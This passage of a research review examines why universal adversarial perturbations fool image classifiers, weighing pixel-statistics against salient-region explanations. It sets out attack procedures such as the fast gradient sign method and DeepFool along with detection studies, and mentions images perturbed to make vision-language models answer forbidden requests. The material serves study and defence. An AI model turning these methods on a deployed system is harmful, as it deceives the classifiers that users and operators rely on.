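# Why universal adversarial perturbations fool image classifiers: salient regions or pixel statistics

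## What is a universal adversarial perturbation, and what has to be explained?

A universal adversarial perturbation is a faint pattern of pixel changes that makes an image classifier change its label for most pictures when added to them. It is adversarial because it is computed to cause errors, and universal because the same pattern is used for every picture. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016; presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2017) showed that such patterns exist for the best neural networks of the period and that people can barely see them. Researchers still disagree about why the patterns work. One explanation is based on the pixel statistics of the perturbed images, and another on the image regions that drive the classifier's decision.

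### Classifiers and image-specific perturbations

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for the networks discussed here, has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers and produces one score, called a logit, for each class. ImageNet, the image collection used in most of this research, has 1,000 classes. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1 and can be treated as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) points out that the probability of a class can rise merely because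 the scores of other classes fall, which will matter later.

Universal perturbations came after image-specific ones, which are small patterns computed to change the label of one particular image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the quickest recipe. Take the network's cost *J*, a number that grows as the network does worse on the correct label *y*. Find out, for each pixel value, whether raising it would increase the cost or reduce it. Then move every value by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

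$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here θ is the network's parameters and η is the resulting perturbation. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.25, a simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9 per cent of the perturbed handwritten digits, though people can still read them easily.

Many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a linear score, a weighted sum of *n* inputs. If the weights have average magnitude *m* and every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε*mn*. No input changes by more than ε, but the effect on the score grows with the number of inputs, and images have many. Random noise does not add up this way because its changes agree with the weights about as often as they oppose them, so its expected effect on the sum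 is zero.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a label the attacker chose in advance. In both cases, an image-specific perturbation is made for one image, so the attacker needs access to the network to compute a new one for the next image. The attacker computes a universal perturbation once and then only has to add it to each new image.

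### The formal definition

The size of a perturbation is usually measured with a norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the common ones. The ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels have changed. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ limit of 10 lets every value change by up to 10 units. Carlini and Wagner add that no such metric perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

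Let *x* be an image drawn from a distribution μ of natural images, and let $\hat{k}(x)$ be the label the classifier gives it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call a vector *v* universal if it satisfies two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The perturbation budget is ξ, and δ is the largest share of images that may keep their label. If δ is 0.2, the pattern must change the label of at least four images in five. The fooling rate is the share of images whose label changes.

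The definition compares the classifier's label for the perturbed image with its label for the original image, not with the true label, so an image that was already misclassified counts as fooled if its label changes. The definition also leaves δ open. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, remark that no natural cutoff separates universal perturbations from others, and that the choice depends on context. For targeted attacks, the measure is the targeted success rate, the share of images that receive the chosen label. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, exclude images of the target class from that count, since the network can give them the chosen label without any perturbation.

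### The 2017 procedure and its results

The procedure of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues builds the pattern one training image at a time, starting with *v* at zero. It skips any image whose label the current *v* already changes. For each of the others, it looks for the smallest extra change that would move the perturbed image across the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the classifier's label switches, and adds that change to *v*.

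An approximate method called DeepFool finds the extra change. As Weng and colleagues describe it, DeepFool first estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class. It does this by dividing the gap between that class's score and the current label's score by the length of the gap's gradient. It then steps straight towards the nearest boundary.

Adding up such steps would soon exceed the budget, so after each one the procedure projects *v* back to the closest vector within the limit. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 10, this means clipping every entry to between -10 and 10. The procedure goes through the whole set several times and stops once the fooling rate on the set exceeds the desired level. It does not search for the smallest universal perturbation, and its result is not unique, since shuffling the images gives a different pattern. For five such patterns computed on the network GoogLeNet,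 the normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1, so they pointed in nearly unrelated directions, although they looked alike in style. Nothing in the procedure refers to pixel statistics or image regions, so any peculiarity of the perturbed images in either respect is a side effect.

The experiments used budgets of 2,000 in the ℓ2 norm and 10 in the ℓ∞ norm. Average ImageNet pictures have norms of about 50,000 and 250, so in both cases the pattern had at most about 4 per cent of the size of the image. The two budgets are not equally generous, however. A pattern that uses the full 10 units at each of 150,528 values has an ℓ2 length of nearly 3,900. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the perturbations from 10,000 training images and measured these fooling rates on the 50,000 validation images, which the procedure had not used:

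| Network | ℓ2 budget of 2,000 | ℓ∞ budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

VGG-16 is the most vulnerable network under one budget and nearly the least vulnerable under the other, so the order of the networks probably means little. The overall level of the fooling rates is more informative, and later methods have raised it. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 82.5 per cent for the original method over five older networks with the ℓ∞ budget of 10, and 95.9 per cent for its own method. The weakness also extends beyond convolutional networks, which build up their scores from small local filters. *FG-UAP* (2022) reports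 that its method fooled three vision transformers, which have a different architecture, at rates between 83 and 93 per cent, compared with 95 and 96 per cent for two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and ResNet50.

A universal perturbation does far more damage than random noise of the same size. On CaffeNet, with the ℓ2 norm held at 2,000, the universal perturbation fooled the network on 85 per cent of the validation images, while random vectors of the same length fooled it on 10 per cent. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise would need a length of about 20,000, ten times as great, to change the label of a typical image. They also tested less random perturbations, rescaled to comparable lengths, including one made for a single randomly picked image, the sum of many image-specific perturbations, and the mean of the ImageNet pictures. All of these did much worse than the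 universal perturbation. The single-image result is informative because that perturbation was already adversarial, but for a different image.

Computing a universal perturbation took few images from the start, and later methods need none. The original procedure used 10,000 training images, ten per class, but with only 500, one for every two classes, it still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30 per cent of the validation images. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 method by Khrulkov and Oseledets that passed 60 per cent with 64 images. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, used no photographs. They added the unfinished perturbation to random noise, cropped and enlarged pieces of the result, and used those pieces as the images to attack. They then adjusted the perturbation to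 increase activity in the network's convolutional layers. The average fooling rate on five networks was 89.95 per cent, which suggests that much of what the procedure exploits must be recoverable from the trained network without any photographs.

### How attribution maps work

The salient-region explanation relies on attribution maps, which are heat maps that estimate how much each part of an image contributes to a class score. The many methods for computing these maps measure slightly different things.

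The gradient saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues is the simplest. It records how strongly the score of class *c* would respond to a slight change in each pixel. One pass backwards through the network yields the derivative of the score $S_c$ with respect to every pixel value, and for a colour image the map keeps the largest magnitude among the three channels *q*:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{q} \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijq}} \right|$$

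A bright spot at row *i* and column *j* marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. This sensitivity need not match how much the pixel contributed to the present score. Another weakness, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) observed in *Grad-CAM*, is that pixel-level gradient visualisations are nearly identical for different classes, so in a photograph of a cat and a dog the map for "cat" resembles the map for "dog".

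Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works further up, usually at the last convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of feature maps $A^k$, each a coarse grid showing where in the image a certain feature is present. Grad-CAM asks how much the score $y^c$ of the class would rise if a given feature map grew stronger, averages the answer over the grid to get one weight per map, and adds up the maps with those weights:

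$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

*Z* is the number of cells in the grid. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which keeps only evidence in favour of the class. The result depends on the class, but it is blurry. For a network such as VGG, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image, and a shift much smaller than a cell may not show.

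Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divides a class score among the input pixels. It starts with the whole score at the output neuron and works backwards. Each neuron passes its share back to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, until the score reaches the pixels. If a neuron's share is 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they get 4 and 2. If they contributed 4 and −1, they get 8 and −2, and the negative share counts as evidence against the class. The total stays the same from layer to layer. Bach and colleagues stress that this conservation rule alone does not determine how to divide the score, because other divisions also satisfy it and some of them make no sense as explanations.

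A finding that "the salient region moved" is specific to one kind of map and to the class the map is drawn for. A clean picture of a dog yields a map for "dog". If the classifier labels the perturbed copy "wardrobe", the experimenter can compare the clean picture's map with the perturbed copy's map for either "wardrobe" or "dog", and these comparisons measure different things.

### Two explanations, stated so that they could be false

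The pixel-statistics claim is that a classifier mislabels perturbed images because their pixels follow a different distribution from the pixels of clean images. *PixelDefend* (2017) suggests a version of this idea, that adversarial images may have a much lower probability under the distribution of images than ordinary training and test images do. Pixel statistics here are any quantities that can be computed from the pixels without using the classifier. The simplest is the histogram of pixel values, which ignores where the pixels are. Others include correlations between pixels, the frequency spectrum and the estimated probability of the whole image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues assumed roughly the opposite of the pixel-statistics claim. They expected universal perturbations to be hard to detect because such small patterns would not much affect the distribution of the data.

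According to the salient-region claim, a classifier mislabels perturbed images because the perturbation changes which regions drive its decision. Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, examine the hypothesis that adversarial images fool a network by diverting its attention to another part of the picture. "Attention" here means attribution, shown as the bright part of a heat map, not the attention layers of a transformer.

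Both claims are causal, so each can fail in more than one way. Perturbed images might have ordinary pixel statistics. They might also have unusual statistics that don't cause the error, which would be the case if other equally unusual images kept their labels. Similarly, the salient region might stay where it was while the label changes. It might also move only because the label has changed, since a saliency map for "wardrobe" will tend to differ from one for "dog" whatever caused the mistake. The two claims could both be true. Competing explanations are that the perturbation carries features of its own that the network recognises, and that it exploits the shape of the decision boundaries.

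Kotyan and Vargas based their claims on image-specific attacks on the small pictures of the CIFAR-10 collection, and *PixelDefend* is about adversarial images in general. In their survey, Zhang, Benz and colleagues warn that explanations devised for image-specific perturbations do not easily extend to universal ones. That seems right, because explaining how a pattern made for one picture gets it misclassified does not explain why a single pattern should work on thousands of pictures.

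Papers use the word "salient" for three different things. It can mean the region of the clean image that drives the network's decision. *Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images* (2022), for example, combines saliency maps of the training images, then strengthens the perturbation where the combined map is high and weakens it elsewhere. Kotyan and Vargas focus mainly on the region that drives the decision after the attack. For Park and colleagues, the salient regions are patches of the magnified perturbation that stand out to a human viewer, for instance because they resemble a bird's head. These three regions can be in different places. A dog may be in the middle of the photograph, the bird's head in the upper left of the perturbation, and the brightest part of the heat map after the attack along the bottom edge. Evidence about the bird's head would then not directly show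 whether the network has stopped responding to the dog.

### The facts to cover

Any explanation has to account for why the perturbation also works on images that were not used to compute it. In the experiments of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, the fooling rate on validation images was never more than 2.4 percentage points below the rate on the images used to compute the perturbation. The perturbation is therefore not overfitted to those images, and an explanation cannot depend on the details of a particular photograph.

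An explanation must also account for why random noise of the same size fails to fool classifiers. This matters most for the pixel-statistics claim, because the noise changes pixel values too. A defender of the claim has to name a statistic that the universal perturbation disturbs far more than the noise does.

An explanation must also account for dominant labels, the few wrong labels that perturbed images tend to receive. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed images received. The graph fell into separate clusters in which most arrows led to one label, even though the method aimed only to make labels wrong, not to produce particular ones. Abnormal image statistics or a shifted salient region would lead us to expect mistakes, but not the same few wrong labels repeatedly.

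The last fact to explain is transfer, the success of a perturbation on a network other than the one it was computed on. The pattern computed on VGG-19 fooled every other network in the original test on more than half of the images. Transfer initially favors the pixel-statistics claim, because an image's statistics are the same for every network, while its salient regions depend on the network as well as the image. But a pattern could change nine labels in ten on its own network and hardly any on another, so an explanation of why a perturbation fools most images may not explain why it transfers, or vice versa.

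## Do adversarial images have different pixel statistics from clean images?

Nearly all the evidence on the pixel-statistics claim is about whether perturbed images have unusual statistics, not whether those statistics cause the wrong labels. Most of it comes from researchers who wanted to build detectors, which are programs that flag attacked images. They studied image-specific perturbations, and whether they found a difference depended on the statistic they chose and the size of the perturbation.

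### Low-ranked principal components

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) reported an early positive result in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*. They used principal component analysis, which ranks the directions in which a collection of images varies, from most variance to least. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph mostly have similar values, so the first components are broad gradations of light and colour. The last components are fine pixel-to-pixel differences that photographs hardly contain.

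Hendrycks and Gimpel centred the training images about zero, computed their covariance matrix, and factored it as $U\Sigma U^{\mathsf T}$. The columns of *U* are the components and Σ holds the variance along each. They then transformed each image *x* into

$$\Sigma^{-1/2}U^{\mathsf T}x$$

PCA whitening expresses the image as one coefficient per component, divided by the standard deviation of the training images along that component. The division magnifies small changes along components where the training images vary little. If clean images have a standard deviation of 0.01 along some late component, a shift of 0.05 becomes five standard deviations. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the variance of the late coefficients as their detection score, which they could compute from raw pixels alone. For a Tiny-ImageNet picture, which has 12,288 values, the late coefficients were those from the 10,000th onward.

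Hendrycks and Gimpel attacked images from Tiny-ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One attack was the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes a single step, here of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. The other took repeated steps of 1. They measured detection quality as the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. Detection quality was 100 per cent for the one-step attack on all three collections. For the iterative attack, it was 92.4 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet, 92.8 on CIFAR-10 and 100 on MNIST. They also tried to make adversarial images whose late coefficients had ordinary variance. They found none for MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 the search failed for 92 per cent of the images. If that had held up, it would have been good evidence for the pixel-statistics claim, since it would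 have been hard to cause the error without also causing the odd statistic.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, reproduced the MNIST result but traced it to the images' borders. Each MNIST digit is centred in a larger frame, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 components consist largely of those pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, so nearly any change to the border looks abnormal. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. They also showed that some adversarial images have the same low-ranked components as the originals, so an image can fool a classifier without this abnormality.

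The disagreement over CIFAR-10 is probably due in part to perturbation size. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a one-step attack that changes each of the 3,072 values by 10/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 2.2. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen label, and in one of their CIFAR-10 experiments the average length was 0.169. A universal perturbation with the usual budget of 10/255 is closer in size to the one-step attack, so the test would probably flag it. But it would probably also flag random noise of 10/255, because independent noise has the same variance in every direction, including the directions in which photographs hardly vary.

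### The discrepancy between two sets of images

The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares two sets of images rather than judging one image at a time. For a function *f* that turns an image into a number, one can take its average over each set and subtract. The MMD is the largest such difference that any function in a chosen class 𝓕 can produce:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big(\mathbb E_{x\sim P}[f(x)]-\mathbb E_{y\sim Q}[f(y)]\big)$$

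*P* and *Q* are the distributions behind the two sets. In practice researchers choose a kernel *k*, a formula for how similar two images are, and it fixes the class of functions. The squared discrepancy then becomes

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[k(x,x')]+\mathbb E[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(x,y)]$$

where *x* and *x′* are two images from the first distribution, and *y* and *y′* two from the second. If the average similarity is 0.30 within each set but only 0.28 across them, the squared discrepancy is 0.04. If both sets come from the same distribution it is zero, apart from sampling error. A resampling procedure estimates how large the discrepancy gets by chance, and the test rejects "same distribution" when the resulting p-value is below 0.05.

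*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) applied this test to raw inputs with a Gaussian kernel, whose similarity score falls as the Euclidean distance between two images grows. The paper counted an attack as confidently detected if the test rejected in all 200 repetitions. On MNIST, sets of 50 images were enough to detect the one-step attack at a strength of 0.275 (on a scale from 0 to 1). An attack that changed about 16 pixels per digit required 100 images, and an attack on a support vector machine required only 10. An attack on a decision tree changed a single pixel on average, and the test missed it even with 500 images.

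Grosse and colleagues also measured the discrepancy for digits that they had altered in ways that were not adversarial. In order of size, the values on MNIST were:

| Change to the digits | MMD from the training digits |
|---|---|
| Decision-tree attack, about 1 pixel | 0.100 |
| None | 0.105 |
| Saliency-map attack, about 20 pixels | 0.140 |
| One-step attack, strength 0.07 | 0.281 |
| Mirroring | 0.306 |
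| Support-vector attack, strength 0.25 | 0.524 |
| One-step attack, strength 0.275 | 0.603 |
| Gaussian blur | 1.021 |
| Subsampling | 2.159 |

Blurring the digits increased their MMD from the training set more than any of the attacks did. The decision-tree attack did not change the MMD at all, though it changed the tree's labels. The MMD therefore tracks how much an image has changed much better than it tracks whether a classifier gets the image wrong.

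Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their stronger attack, which was not designed to evade it. With sets of 100 images, the test no longer detected a difference between adversarial and clean images at p = 0.05, and on CIFAR-10 it did not detect one even with all 10,000 test images. They concluded that statistical tests would need substantial changes to detect adversarial examples.

However, a test can fail to reject even when two distributions differ, and this test turned out to be weak. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, including some with budgets as large as 20 units per pixel, so small perturbations can't be the whole reason for it. The paper attributed the failure to the Gaussian kernel, which weighs all differences between images uniformly, and to earlier users not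 tuning the kernel's width. On the two attacks for which the paper compared kernels, the Gaussian kernel did much better after tuning, as did a kernel that a neural network learns from raw pixels. The pixels of adversarial images therefore do seem to follow a different distribution, but a learned kernel does not reveal which property of the pixels differs.

SAMMD, the test that Gao and colleagues recommend, compares the activations that the images produce in the later layers of a trained classifier, so it does not measure pixel statistics in the sense used here.

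### Likelihood under a generative model

*PixelDefend* tested a more general statistic, the probability of the whole image. It used a PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel value from the values before it, row by row. Multiplying the predictions gives the probability of the image:

$$p(X)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The PixelCNN learned only from clean CIFAR-10 pictures, with no information about the attacks or the classifier. The probabilities it assigns to pictures are tiny, so *PixelDefend* converts them into bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode one pixel value. A higher number means a less probable picture, and clean CIFAR-10 test pictures average 3.0 bits.

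With a budget of 8 units per pixel, all four adversarial attacks in the study lowered the likelihoods. They included DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, for which the change was smaller than for the one-step attack but still clear. This is the best early evidence that adversarial images are improbable as images. It is also where the causal claim runs into trouble, because the study included random noise with the same budget. The noise pushed 9,874 of the 10,000 test pictures above 4.5 bits, a level that only 175 of the clean ones exceeded. A ResNet classifier's accuracy nevertheless fell only from 92.0 to 87.3 per cent. The table gives its accuracy under each attack, and again after a repair step in which the PixelCNN moved each picture towards more probable pixel values:

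| Perturbation (up to 8 units) | ResNet accuracy | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% |
| Random noise | 87% | 83% |
| One-step attack | 15% | 46% |
| Iterative attack | 0% | 46% |
| DeepFool | 6% | 80% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0% | 78% |

Random noise was among the easiest perturbations to detect but did the least harm, while Carlini and Wagner's attack was among the hardest to detect and reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. If low probability were enough to cause errors, perturbations that are easier to detect should tend to do more harm.

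*PixelDefend* attributes the ResNet's resistance to noise to an inductive bias, a tendency built into the kind of model rather than learned from the data. To show that the data do not guarantee this resistance, it constructs a second classifier, which copies the ResNet on pictures below 4.5 bits and guesses at random on those above. This classifier would get about 90.6 per cent of clean pictures right but only 11 per cent of noisy ones. The construction proves that a classifier can do well on ordinary pictures and fail on improbable ones, but it doesn't show that real networks fail because pictures are improbable. The ResNet evidently did not, since it labelled most of the improbable noisy pictures correctly. Some property other than likelihood must distinguish the improbable pictures that fool the network from those that do not.

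The repair results don't establish that low probability caused the errors, though they look like better causal evidence because accuracy recovered as the pictures became more probable. The repair could change each pixel value by up to 16 units, twice the size of the attack, so it could have restored the labels by erasing the adversarial pattern, whatever the reason that pattern fooled the network.

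*PixelDefend* also suggests that low probability explains why adversarial images transfer between classifiers, since classifiers trained on the same pictures would all lack training examples from the same improbable regions. The noise results count against this too, because two networks handled the same kind of improbable picture well. The second network, a VGG, had an accuracy of 89 per cent on clean pictures and 88 per cent on noisy ones.

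### Spectrum, gradients and texture

Later detectors replaced the single statistic with many simple ones. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a 2021 review by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, describes a detector that fits standard curves to the contrast-normalised pixel values, a technique from measuring image quality. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) found that simple features of the frequency spectrum detect AutoAttack, a widely used bundle of strong attacks, with very high accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

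The most thorough recent version is the detector in *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reduces each image to 51 numbers. Nine describe the frequency spectrum, such as the share of energy in the low, middle and high bands. Another 39 describe gradients, meaning how sharply and in which directions brightness changes from pixel to pixel. Two more cover edges and texture, and the last is an MMD score against a reference set of normal images. A small conventional classifier then uses these numbers, which come from the image alone, to decide whether the image is adversarial.

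Yang and colleagues used 3,000 attacked and 3,000 clean pictures for each of four kinds of adversarial image. When the detector was trained and tested on the same kind, its best version for each classified 99.6 to 99.9 per cent of pictures correctly, including 99.7 per cent for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which had defeated the early MMD test. Accuracy was lower on unfamiliar attacks. A version trained on Carlini and Wagner's attack got 89.8 per cent on DAmageNet, a ready-made set of adversarial ImageNet pictures. Accuracy again depended on the size of the perturbation, rising from 86.8 per cent at a budget of 16 units to 94.8 per cent at 64 on images perturbed to make vision-language models answer forbidden requests.

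The share of energy in the middle frequencies and the evenness of the spectrum were among the measures that contributed most to the detector's decisions. These measures are more informative than a learned kernel because they are specific properties that someone could manipulate. Yang and colleagues also give a proof that a linear rule can separate a clean image from its perturbed copy whenever the 51 numbers shift by more than their natural variation. The proof does not depend on the label changing, so it also applies to harmless noise.

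### Differences in spread

The newest of these tests takes issue with the MMD itself. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, argue that MMD tests respond mainly to a shift in the average and miss differences in spread. In theory, with a suitable kernel, the MMD is zero only for identical distributions, so given unlimited images the test would register any difference. With ten or twenty images it can easily fail to register that one set is more scattered than the other. Zhou and colleagues therefore measure the scatter directly:

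$$V_P=\mathbb E\big[k(f(x),f(x))\big]-\mathbb E\big[k(f(x),f(x'))\big]$$

Here *f*(*x*) stands for the activations that image *x* produces in the classifier's next-to-last layer. USAD uses a Gaussian kernel, so the first term is always 1 and *V* is 1 minus the average similarity of two different images. The test statistic is the squared difference between the *V* of the clean set and the *V* of the suspect set. For a second statistic, USAD adds slight random noise to each image many times and compares how much the activations fluctuate. It then combines the two statistics.

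On CIFAR-10, an iterative attack changed each pixel by at most 4 units. SAMMD detected 29 per cent of the attacked sets when each set had ten images, and 83 per cent when each had 50. The spread statistic alone and USAD each detected all of the ten-image sets. Zhou and colleagues caution that their test checks whether two distributions are equal, so a harmless change in the images can also lead to a rejection.

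*USAD* and SAMMD provide very little evidence for the pixel-statistics explanation because both measure network features. The classifier computes its logits directly from the next-to-last layer, so an image's label cannot change unless its activations there change. A difference in those activations is therefore part of the error to be explained. Only the measures that use raw pixels can support the explanation: the principal components, the MMD as Grosse and colleagues applied it, the learned pixel kernel, the PixelCNN likelihood, and the spectral, gradient and texture measures.

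### From detecting an attack to explaining an error

None of the experiments above tested a universal perturbation. Aldahdooh and colleagues also list no universal attack among those used to test more than thirty detectors, although their review describes universal perturbations elsewhere. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) points out that the existence of universal perturbations does not mean that image-specific ones are regular, so results for one kind need not hold for the other.

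Adding the same pattern *v* to every image in a set shifts the average image by *v*, apart from clipping at 0 and 255. If a given pixel's value has a standard deviation of 60 units across photographs, its average over 10,000 photographs is accurate to about 0.6 units, so a shift of 10 is easy to see. A universal perturbation should therefore be easy to detect in a large enough set, perhaps easier than image-specific perturbations that point in different directions and partly cancel. But a fixed pattern of random noise with the same length shifts the average image just as far, and in the CaffeNet comparison by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, such noise seldom changed a label.

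A classifier can mislabel an image that has ordinary pixel statistics. Grosse and colleagues argue that adversarial images must follow a different distribution from the training images, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. By that reasoning, it would also make no mistakes on clean test images, but their own MNIST network mislabelled 0.8 per cent of clean digits, and their decision tree about a third.

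A detectable difference is thus good evidence that someone has altered an image, which is all a detector needs. To explain the error, a statistic must change when the label changes and stay the same when it does not. The MMD and the likelihood both fail this test on the blurred digits and the noisy photographs, but a narrower property of the pixels might still pass. For example, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) attributes the success of universal perturbations to networks' sensitivity to high frequencies. To test such a claim, an experimenter has to alter the property itself and see whether the network still makes the mistake.

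## Does the spatial pattern matter more than the pixel values?

The histogram is the easiest pixel statistic to test, because moving a perturbation's values to different pixels keeps the histogram and changes nearly everything else. Moving them would remove most of the perturbation's effect on a linear score like the one Goodfellow and colleagues used.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a linear score gives half of them a weight of +1 and the other half a weight of −1, and a perturbation adds 10 wherever the weight is +1 and subtracts 10 wherever it is −1. The score rises by 10 × 150,528, or 1,505,280. Shuffling the perturbation at random leaves 75,264 entries of +10 and 75,264 of −10, but most of their effects on the score now cancel, as with random noise. The score typically changes by 10 × √150,528, or about 3,880, which is about 388 times less than before.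 Shuffling would hardly change the histogram of the perturbed image, because a universal perturbation does not depend on which pixels of a given picture are light or dark.

The factor of 388 is only an illustration, because a deep network is not a single weighted sum. Still, the histogram alone could explain a network's mistakes only if the network behaved very differently from a linear score.

### Attempts at scrambling

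The direct test would be to shuffle the pixels of a real universal perturbation and measure the fooling rate again. That experiment seems to be missing from the literature, but a few similar ones have been published.

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, worked with 125 image-specific perturbations for OverFeat, an early ImageNet network. They made new noise by independently sampling each pixel's value from the perturbation's values, which roughly keeps the histogram but discards the spatial pattern. They compared this with Gaussian noise of the same variance, to which the original photographs were very resistant. The resampled noise changed labels more often than the Gaussian noise because it contained more extreme values. The histogram therefore has some effect of its own, though probably a smaller one for universal perturbations with an ℓ∞ budget of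 10, which rules out extreme values.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether image-specific perturbations also mislead people who see a picture for about 63 milliseconds. To check that the perturbations did not simply spoil the picture, the experiment also included pictures with the perturbation turned upside down. A flip exactly preserves the perturbation's histogram and its amounts of fine and coarse detail. Shuffling destroys the texture along with the layout, so a flipped universal perturbation would be a stricter test than a shuffled one.

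Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, rearranged a real universal perturbation in blocks rather than pixel by pixel. Their starting pattern fooled ResNet50 on 80.3 per cent of images and looked like coral, most clearly in its corners. The fooling rate was 81.1 per cent when they pasted the top left quarter over the centre, and 84.3 per cent when they filled the centre with four copies of a smaller block. They chose blocks with a strong coral texture rather than at random, but the results still suggest that the overall layout matters little as long as the local texture survives. Park and colleagues also found that targeted universal perturbations still work when shifted.

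### Images as sums of waves

A stronger version of the pixel-statistics explanation is therefore about texture, meaning how the values of nearby pixels relate to one another. Fourier analysis gives a way to measure this. It treats an image as a sum of waves, each a regular alternation of light and dark with its own spacing, direction and strength. For an image of *N* by *N* pixels, the discrete Fourier transform computes

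$$S(x)_{u,v}=\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x_{m,n}\,e^{-2\pi i(um+vn)/N}$$

where $x_{m,n}$ is the value at row *m* and column *n*. The magnitude of $S_{u,v}$ is the strength of the wave that completes *u* cycles down the image and *v* cycles across it. In a 224-pixel image the finest wave completes 112 cycles, so it switches between light and dark at every pixel. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, which are the broad gradations. Random shuffling spreads a pattern's energy about evenly over all frequencies. The frequency spectrum, which detectors of adversarial images already use, can thus distinguish a universal perturbation from its shuffled copy, while the histogram can't.

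The structure of convolutional networks also suggests that they should be sensitive to waves. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so a wave comes out with the same frequency, only stronger or weaker. Tsuzuku and Sato (2019), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to the Directions of Fourier Basis Functions*, considered a stack of such layers without the nonlinear steps, and with filters that wrap around the image's edges. They proved that the input change this stack amplifies most is a single wave, in some mixture of colours, or a combination of a few waves if some layers also shrink the image. Real networks have nonlinear steps, so the proof only suggests where to look for weaknesses.

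Tsuzuku and Sato then added single waves to images and recorded how many labels changed. For ImageNet they chose one frequency and used it on four networks, with a budget of 10 units per pixel. They compared it with random noise and with whichever of the published perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did best on each network:

| Network | Random noise | One wave | Best 2017 perturbation |
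|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 8.2% | 34.6% | 45.5% |
| ResNet50 | 8.5% | 38.7% | 49.7% |
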